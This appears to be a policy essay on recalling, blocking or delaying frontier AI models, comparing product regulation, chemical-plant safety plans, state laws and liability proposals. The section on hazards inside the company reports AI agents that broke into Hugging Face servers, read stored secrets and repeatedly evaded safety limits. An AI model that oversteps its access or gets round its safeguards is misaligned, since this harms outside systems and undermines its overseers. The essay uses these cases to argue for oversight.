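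The regulator would still have to find the businesses. The House chairmen recommend an AI "bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product much as a food label lists ingredients. The Trump administration is considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials mainly hope to embarrass companies into using something else. The same information would help in a recall, but a confidential register would be safer than a public one because attackers could use a public list to find companies running a model with a known flaw.

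The reply is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can get weights through BitTorrent instead of Hugging Face and run a small model at home instead of on Amazon. MacCarthy compares a ban on dangerous models to gun control, but a gun that escapes a ban arms one person at a time, while anyone can copy a model file. His comparison with child sexual abuse images is closer. Laws against possessing them let the police act and make platforms remove them, but the images still circulate for years after they are discovered.

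A ban could still stop some attackers. NTIA notes that large, heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal orders have more effect. An impulsive or unskilled person may give up if the model isn't on the first page of search results. But the attackers with the most skill and money, who could probably do the most damage, could get round the ban most easily by renting computers in another country or buying their own.

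In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool made in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker could have kept using that model even if every Korean company had deleted its own copies beforehand.

### How much evidence should block a release

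If copies can't be retrieved, the last good opportunity to prevent misuse comes before release. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web project Drupal, accepts this but thinks governments should rarely block a release. In *Responsibility follows control*, he argues that each business should answer for what it controls, so the developer would be responsible for testing, the platform for the origin of files, and the product builder for what the model is allowed to do. He thinks a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

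Buytaert's second condition is sensible, since attackers can switch to another model, but the evidence for the first may come too late. NTIA points out that researchers mostly study the abilities of models that are already public, so evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after release. In 2024 the agency found too little evidence to restrict open weights. It also listed drawbacks of restricting them, including less outside scrutiny of models and slower safety research, and its discussion of policy options warned that talent might move to countries with looser rules.

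Buytaert had seen no public evidence by July 2026 that an open model made mass-casualty attacks or comparable harm much easier, though he expected one to do so eventually. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The House chairmen note that Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. This may not be the kind of harm Buytaert meant, since a tool for breaking into computers doesn't necessarily cause a catastrophe, but it leaves governments little time to gather more evidence. The gap between a closed model gaining this ability and an open model matching it, which NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", was about five months.

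Requiring clear evidence of catastrophe seems reasonable for a permanent ban but too strict for a short delay. A government can still allow a harmless model's release after delaying it for three months, but it can't reverse a decision to allow a dangerous one.

### Substitutes for getting copies back

Delisting a model is still worthwhile, even though existing copies remain. GitHub told NTIA that most material on the public internet stays obscure unless platforms help people find it. Removing a model from Hugging Face keeps it away from people who would have downloaded it casually, including developers who didn't know about the flaw. The platform should leave a notice in its place that explains what was wrong and links to a corrected version. Otherwise, a developer may take the missing page for a technical fault and find a copy elsewhere. Platforms should also look for re-uploads and known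 derivatives, though they will miss copies that have been renamed or altered.

A warning can prevent more accidents than delisting because it also reaches people who already have the model. It should name the affected versions and the dangerous uses, and suggest a temporary measure, such as disconnecting version 4.1 from email. A warning about misuse is harder to write, because if it describes a new way to make a model attack power stations, criminals may learn from it which model to download. The provider would do better to alert power companies first and publish the details once those companies have had time to prepare, as software companies do with security flaws.

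Protecting likely targets works whichever model an attacker uses, so it doesn't depend on finding copies. Özcan and colleagues suggest stronger cybersecurity standards for energy grids and nuclear facilities, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone might need to make a dangerous virus. NTIA similarly suggests restricting physical materials where a model could help people make dangerous objects. These protections can be expensive, and hospitals and small water companies may take years to install them. If open models match closed ones in five months, targets need to start preparing when the closed model appears.

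#### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release makes a model available gradually so that developers can find problems while they can still correct them. A company could first offer a hosted version, then let approved researchers study the weights, and only then publish them. During the first stage, the company would have logs of how the model was used and could shut it off.

For the most capable models, Özcan and colleagues propose allowing downloads only by researchers whose identity and qualifications the developer has checked, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank do. Meta tried a form of this with LLaMA and lost control of the model within about a week. Researchers should therefore examine the most dangerous models on machines the developer controls, without being able to copy the weights. Özcan and colleagues suggest similar closed test environments as a middle ground. This would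 make some experiments harder, but otherwise a leak from one university would move a model from the second stage to the third.

The hosted stage can't reveal everything, because filters may hide what the weights can do without them and attackers may wait for the open version to avoid being watched. A company also has a commercial reason to keep the stages short, especially if a rival is about to publish a similar model.

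#### More proof for open weights than for a hosted service

A developer should have to prove more before publishing weights than before offering the same model as a hosted service, because a mistake costs more when nobody can switch the model off. Suppose a three-month delay for testing costs users $30 million in lost benefits. There is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that would cause $10 billion of damage if the weights were public, and the tests have a 50% chance of finding it:

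expected harm avoided = chance of a flaw × chance that tests find it × damage

For open weights, the tests would avoid 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $50 million, of expected harm, so the delay is worthwhile. If the provider of a hosted model could switch it off in time to prevent 90% of the damage, the tests would avoid only $5 million, and on those figures the provider should release the model and watch it closely. The figures are invented, and both estimates depend on the developer correcting or withholding a model that fails the tests.

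DeepSeek has adopted a version of this principle. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy that requires separate approval for offering a model as a hosted service and for releasing its weights. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek says it will test every model whose weights it plans to release without the filters that protect its hosted service. This is the right test, since people who download the weights won't have those filters.

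DeepSeek's AI risk management policy sorts models into three tiers for each danger (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Models in the lowest tier are less capable than the strongest open model, and DeepSeek can publish them once they pass its safety evaluation. A model that matches or beats the strongest open model needs further analysis, stricter safeguards and approval from the company's ethics committee. If it also matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek must show that the remaining risk is well short of its "red lines" before publishing the weights.

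These tiers depend on what competitors have released. If another company published a model that was very good at designing cyberattacks, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would drop into the lowest tier. This has some logic, because keeping the second model private would do little to stop attackers who already had the first. NTIA also compares open models with what is already available, but it warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another. A second model may be cheaper to run or easier to strip of its safeguards.

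OpenAI took more precautions than most developers before releasing gpt-oss. It delayed the release in July 2025, then fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see what an attacker could achieve. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models and published the weights. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

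Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open models, still rarely publish safety tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by the day of release. The companies may have done other tests privately.

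DeepSeek's new policy also leaves the decision to the company. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, product and other teams, and it invites outside experts when it thinks they are necessary. For models in the highest tier, an independent tester should repeat the main tests, including an attempt to remove the safeguards, before the weights go online. If that attempt succeeds cheaply, the developer should assume that attackers will do the same and assess the model as if it had no safeguards.

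## Whether product regimes fit frontier AI better than site-bound safety plans

If nobody can get back a model that strangers have copied, the rules for chemical plants may seem the better guide, because a plant's operator plans to keep the danger inside in the first place. But a provider can correct a hosted model faster than any carmaker can repair its cars. Six questions help to decide which approach suits a particular hazard:

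| Question | Chemical plant | Car, drug or kettle | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the hazard? | On one site | With many owners | On the developer's servers, then wherever people use the model |
| Who can act on it? | The operator | Makers, sellers and owners | Mainly the provider if hosted; each holder if the weights are public |
| What can anyone know before release? | Most of the possible accidents | The common faults | Some of the abilities, few of the uses |
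| How fast does harm spread? | In minutes, over a limited area | Usually over months or years | Sometimes in hours, across borders |
| Can anyone undo a release? | No, escaped gas is gone | Partly, through a recall | Quickly if hosted; hardly at all if the weights are public |
| Does society survive the first failure? | Yes, though the neighbours may not | Yes | Almost always so far, but perhaps not in the worst case |

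A hosted model in everyday use is like a product in most ways. Its users are widely spread, nobody can list their requests in advance, and most failures hurt only a few people. Public weights are harder to classify. People have their own copies, as they do with cars, but those copies are as hard to recover as gas that has leaked from a plant. A model that a company is still testing isn't a product yet, and it runs on servers controlled by one operator.

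### What a plan can't foresee

Chlorine behaves the same way in every plant, so an operator can work out how a leak might start and how far the gas would drift. The danger from a general-purpose model often depends on what a customer connects it to, as with version 4.1 and email. To cover that danger in a safety plan, the developer would have to predict every customer's setup. A reporting system can instead pick up the fault from the first few firms' complaints.

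Some faults are also too rare for tests to find. Suppose a model does 100 million jobs a day and causes harm in one job out of 10 million. By the rule of three, the developer would need 30 million test jobs without a failure to be fairly sure that the rate was lower than that. Users would get through 30 million jobs in about seven hours. The cost of the fault then depends on how long it lasts:

harm before correction = jobs per day × chance of harm per job × cost of each harm × days until correction

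If a fault causes ten harms a day at $10,000 each, it costs $100,000 a day. The total is $400,000 if the provider takes four days to act, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, and $365 million if it takes ten years, as General Motors did with its ignition switch. A product regime could therefore work very well for hosted models, provided that somebody notices the fault and the provider doesn't spend years disputing it.

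The Collingridge dilemma is that people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gives this as part of the reason Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. He says that detailed rules in 2023 and 2024 might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. A product regulator partly avoids the dilemma because it can wait for a fault to appear and then order a specific repair, as long as a repair is still possible.

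Product regulators have also learned from their own failures. Congress ordered carmakers to send early-warning data after the Firestone tyre failures. Three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to build Sentinel, a system for monitoring drug safety. Plant regulators learn from accidents too, but each safety plan covers one operator's site. A national database could show that five companies' models share a fault.

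A product regime can also begin before the sale. Medicines and airliners need approval first, and regulators ordered the A320 repair even though nobody had died.

### When the first failure costs too much

Product regulators usually act after people have been hurt, and often only after many cases. A drug may harm about 50 patients before doctors have sent in enough reports for regulators to detect a signal. Society can bear 50 cases of liver damage while officials work out which drug caused them, but if the harm were an engineered epidemic, officials could not wait for a second one before acting.

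Amodei considers cars, aircraft and drugs the best analogy for AI for now, but thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble weapons-usable nuclear materials, perhaps relatively soon. Rules for such materials have to keep them from people who would misuse them from the start, and the same is true of rules for the weights of a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

A safety plan also has a weakness, because it can only cover catastrophes that somebody has imagined. Surveillance can help if it includes near misses, since even an unprecedented catastrophe will probably involve some steps that have happened before. When a model tries something alarming and fails, the developer learns about a danger that its plan may have left out.

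The better argument for a safety plan is that it makes the company show, before anyone is at risk, why its precautions should be enough. If the regulator waits for evidence of harm instead, the regulator has to show that the precautions were inadequate. That is acceptable for an annoying fault in a hosted chatbot, but public weights can't be recalled, so the evidence would come too late to act on.

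### Hazards that start inside the company

Several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that no customer had used, including the main model behind the July attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security-monitoring tool. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

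OpenAI also suspended internal use of an experimental model because it kept getting around its safety limits, according to *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions*. Earlier models stopped when they met a barrier, but this one would spend hours looking for a way through. The same persistence had helped it disprove a famous conjecture in geometry. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" pointed out that the company had lost a "well loved system" that had been speeding up its work. A company that uses a model for research has a reason to keep it running, even if it doesn't plan to sell it.

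A recall would have achieved nothing in these cases, because there were no customers to notify and no copies to repair. But OpenAI controlled its test environment much as an operator controls a plant. A good plan could have limited what the agents could reach, assigned someone to watch them, and given that person the authority to stop the test. Hugging Face was in roughly the position of the neighbouring sites that a Seveso III safety report has to cover. The analogy is weaker here because planners can put a safe distance between a refinery and a school, but an agent that gets onto the internet can reach any connected computer within seconds.

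The incidents are also evidence that the existing plans don't work well enough. California had required OpenAI to publish and follow a safety framework since January, but the attack still happened in July, weeks after warning signs appeared. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had not discovered or disclosed two "critical" ones until months after they happened. A chemical company would rarely need months to notice a serious leak. An AI company's plan therefore has to include surveillance of its own agents, a practice borrowed from product regulation, even for models it only uses internally.

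### The laws in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have already mixed the two approaches. Their laws require the largest developers to write a plan, and require developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, as makers of drugs and cars report problems. The texts are very similar:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
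| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Pay for an independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Authority that can recall or switch off a model | None | None | None |

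The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to have a framework for managing catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. New York and Illinois copied this requirement. In all three states, a developer must publish a report on a new model only once it "deploys" the model, which means letting a third party use it for something other than research or testing. For a model that stays inside the company, the state mostly has to rely on the framework and the developer's confidential summaries. A summary every three months would probably have been too slow for the Hugging Face attack, because the warning signs appeared only weeks before.

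Employees may be a better source, because they see internal models every day. Illinois has the strongest protection for them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer there must let staff report dangers anonymously, update them monthly on its response, and share the reports with its directors quarterly. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

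Illinois is also the only one of the three to require audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate sent it to the House, bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and developers from making the fee depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and describes any material departure from the law's requirements in a report. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

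But the auditor mainly checks whether the company has a framework that covers the required topics and whether it follows that framework. A developer could pass every year by following a weak plan. Akerman, a law firm, compares SB 315 to securities law, which makes companies disclose the facts and leaves buyers to judge them. However, an investor who ignores a bad prospectus loses their own money, whereas a cyberattack by an AI model can harm a hospital that never chose to use the model.

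#### No power to recall

None of the three laws lets an authority order a company to recall, withdraw or switch off a model. The usual penalty is a fine, which only the state's attorney general can seek, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In New York and Illinois the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York comes closest to requiring a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the text of the RAISE Act, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but contains no information about whether its models are safe. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of its share of the office's costs. For a company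 with $500 million in revenue, a year of such penalties would be less than 0.1% of revenue. Illinois has a similar rule.

The RAISE Act offers one indirect route to withdrawal. A developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so if the framework promises to withdraw a model whose safeguards fail and the developer doesn't do it, the attorney general can seek a fine. But the developer wrote the promise and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A careful lawyer would advise against making a firm promise at all. An attorney general might also ask a court to stop a dangerous model under the state's general laws, which the Act leaves intact, but the outcome would be uncertain.

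These laws are therefore weaker than either of the systems they resemble. They don't authorize recall orders like NHTSA's, and the states copied the duty to write a site plan but left out the power to close the site.

Politics explains much of this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the federal government to hold each developer's published framework to minimum standards, which would address the problem of developers faithfully following weak plans. Illinois has prepared for federal standards of this kind, since companies will be able to meet some of the state's requirements by complying with equivalent federal rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

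### A power to block a release or reverse it

Amodei's essay appeared on 10 June 2026, two days before the government forced Anthropic to shut down two models. He argued that frontier models should be tested and audited as aircraft are, and that the government should be able to have a release "blocked or reversed" if a model fails. The power would cover the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

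Anthropic (2026) published the details in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would have to hire an independent evaluator and give it access to its most capable models and its unredacted risk reports. A government agency could then act in four situations:

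- the company has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation
- the evaluator was not independent or not qualified
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access
- the company's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards on.

The agency could fine the company or stop it from releasing further models until it had fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could make the company restrict a model already in use, which for a hosted model amounts to a recall.

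This goes well beyond the plan OpenAI published eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that compared the two, points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan can't block a release.

Anthropic's version still depends heavily on the evaluator. One safeguard it suggests would let the agency act only on the four listed violations, never on its own view of the risk. That would prevent some abuse, but it might also have delayed officials in June, when the warning came from Amazon's researchers rather than an appointed evaluator. A company might also seek out a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high, and making this compulsory would be sensible.

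The proposal also does less about hazards inside a company. Its risk reports would have to cover much riskier models that the company uses only internally, but the main penalty is a ban on releasing new models, which wouldn't stop a test that had gone wrong. The agency would need a separate power to halt tests, closer to a factory inspector's than to the FAA's.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The first charge has some merit, because the cost of testing matters less to a large company. Evaluations costing $20 million a year would take 4% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.1% at one with $20 billion. The thresholds protect small companies from these costs, but not a rival that has only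 just passed them. Public funding for evaluators, which Anthropic also suggests, would reduce the largest companies' advantage.

Academic work on recall, such as that of O'Brien, Ee and Williams, has focused more on how to prepare for a shutdown than on who may order one. Yale law professor Ramakrishnan addresses the question of authority in his 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce their models' risks, and he doesn't think lawsuits alone can do this.

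### Treating the developer as a manufacturer

Other reformers would rely more on the courts. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill that any state could adopt. It classifies a frontier model as a product, even if people only access it over a network, and its developer as the manufacturer. A developer couldn't escape liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own or unexpectedly.

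Suppose a software company builds a medication assistant on another developer's model, and the assistant gives care-home residents the wrong doses, causing $10 million in harm. If a court finds the model defective and both companies at fault, the residents can collect the whole amount from either. If the court assigns 70% of the responsibility to the developer and the developer has paid the full amount, it can reclaim $3 million from the software company. If the software company has gone bankrupt, the developer bears that loss instead of the residents. The developer also can't use a contract to make its customers pay the developer's share.

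To decide whether a model was defective, a court would look at how the developer tested the model, how the developer monitored it after release, and whether there was a process for updating or withdrawing it. The court would also ask whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, since a stop button that nobody could reach before the damage was done would not be enough to clear the developer.

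The bill treats open weights strictly. A developer can normally pass responsibility to someone who has substantially altered its model, but not if the developer knew or should have known that releasing the model would make the alteration possible. Since people routinely strip the safeguards from open models, the developer would often remain liable for what the stripped version did. That gives the developer a strong reason to test the model without safeguards before publishing it, and perhaps a reason not to publish it at all.

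The bill may be too broad. It covers anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a sufficiently dangerous model, with no minimum size, so a small company that maintains its own version could count as a manufacturer.

Liability also doesn't give anyone the power to recall a model. It relies on the threat of damages to persuade the developer to recall it voluntarily. But a company worth $50 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay only 5% of it, so it would give the worst outcomes too little weight in its decisions. Liability is best suited to the frequent, moderate harms that product regimes already handle well.

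Ramakrishnan prefers ordinary negligence law, under which a developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care. He argues that product liability has gaps for these models, including internal use, the storage of weights and open release. Negligence law also takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. If a model helps scientists find new drugs, patients gain far more than the developer earns. A developer that had to pay for every harm, however careful it was, might withhold a model that did much more good than damage.

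One proposal would make negligence easier to prove. If a model behaves like a thief or is clearly less safe than people are entitled to expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. This seems fair because only the developer can inspect the training.

Some legislators have proposed the opposite of the institute's bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would free a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. A company that had published a protocol but was merely careless would pay nothing, even though the state would have no assurance that the protocol was any good. Anthropic's framework takes the better position that complying with safety rules should not by itself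 protect a company from lawsuits.

### Whether liability makes companies look away

A developer that investigates a danger creates evidence that a victim's lawyer can use. If it never investigates, it can say it didn't know. Ramakrishnan therefore expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He calls this effect perverse because society depends on those developers to discover the risks.

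The Future of Life Institute's bill partly addresses this. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after a release. If a developer couldn't produce them, a court could assume that the missing records would have counted against it. The court would also consider whether the tests were thorough enough, so a company that had avoided an obvious test would look worse than one that had run it and acted on the result.

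This works for dangers that everyone already knows about, but less well for new ones, which are Ramakrishnan's concern. If an engineer vaguely suspects that a model behaves differently when nobody is watching, no court will expect to find a test for it in the files, and the engineer's manager may prefer not to run one.

The law can protect a company's incident report while still holding the company liable for the harm, as it does for drug companies. California, New York and Illinois exempt developers' incident reports from public-records requests, which should make companies a little more willing to file them, though a court could still order a company to hand over its own documents. Congress or a state could also bar claimants from using the report as evidence while letting them prove the facts in other ways. Outside evaluators would help more, since they don't pay the damages and have less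 reason to avoid bad news.

### Whether officials would misuse a recall power

The June shutdown gave critics of government power a good example. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other comparably capable models, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Just Security reports that Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, called it a "significant escalation in the politicization of AI". An official who can switch off a company's main product can also hint at doing so when the company criticises the president or refuses a contract.

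The best reply is that American officials already use such a power without rules. In August, ARI wrote that the administration was regularly blocking releases on unspecified criteria. A statute could at least specify the criteria. Anthropic suggests that the agency should have to go to court for any penalty, and that its temporary orders for imminent catastrophes should lapse after a set period unless a judge upholds them. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. In June, Anthropic said that eight models other than Fable could produce the code that had alarmed officials. Under that rule, the government would have had to disprove this, explain why Fable was different, or restrict the others too.

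These safeguards would make misuse harder but wouldn't prevent it. Officials could still choose which company to investigate first, and a few weeks offline can ruin a product launch even if the company wins in court. Secret evaluations would make unequal treatment difficult to prove. The agency should therefore publish its findings each time, and the president should not be able to dismiss its head over a single decision.

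Congress would also have to address the power under export law that officials used in June. Otherwise, even with a careful recall procedure in place, an administration that wanted to avoid a judge could send another private letter.
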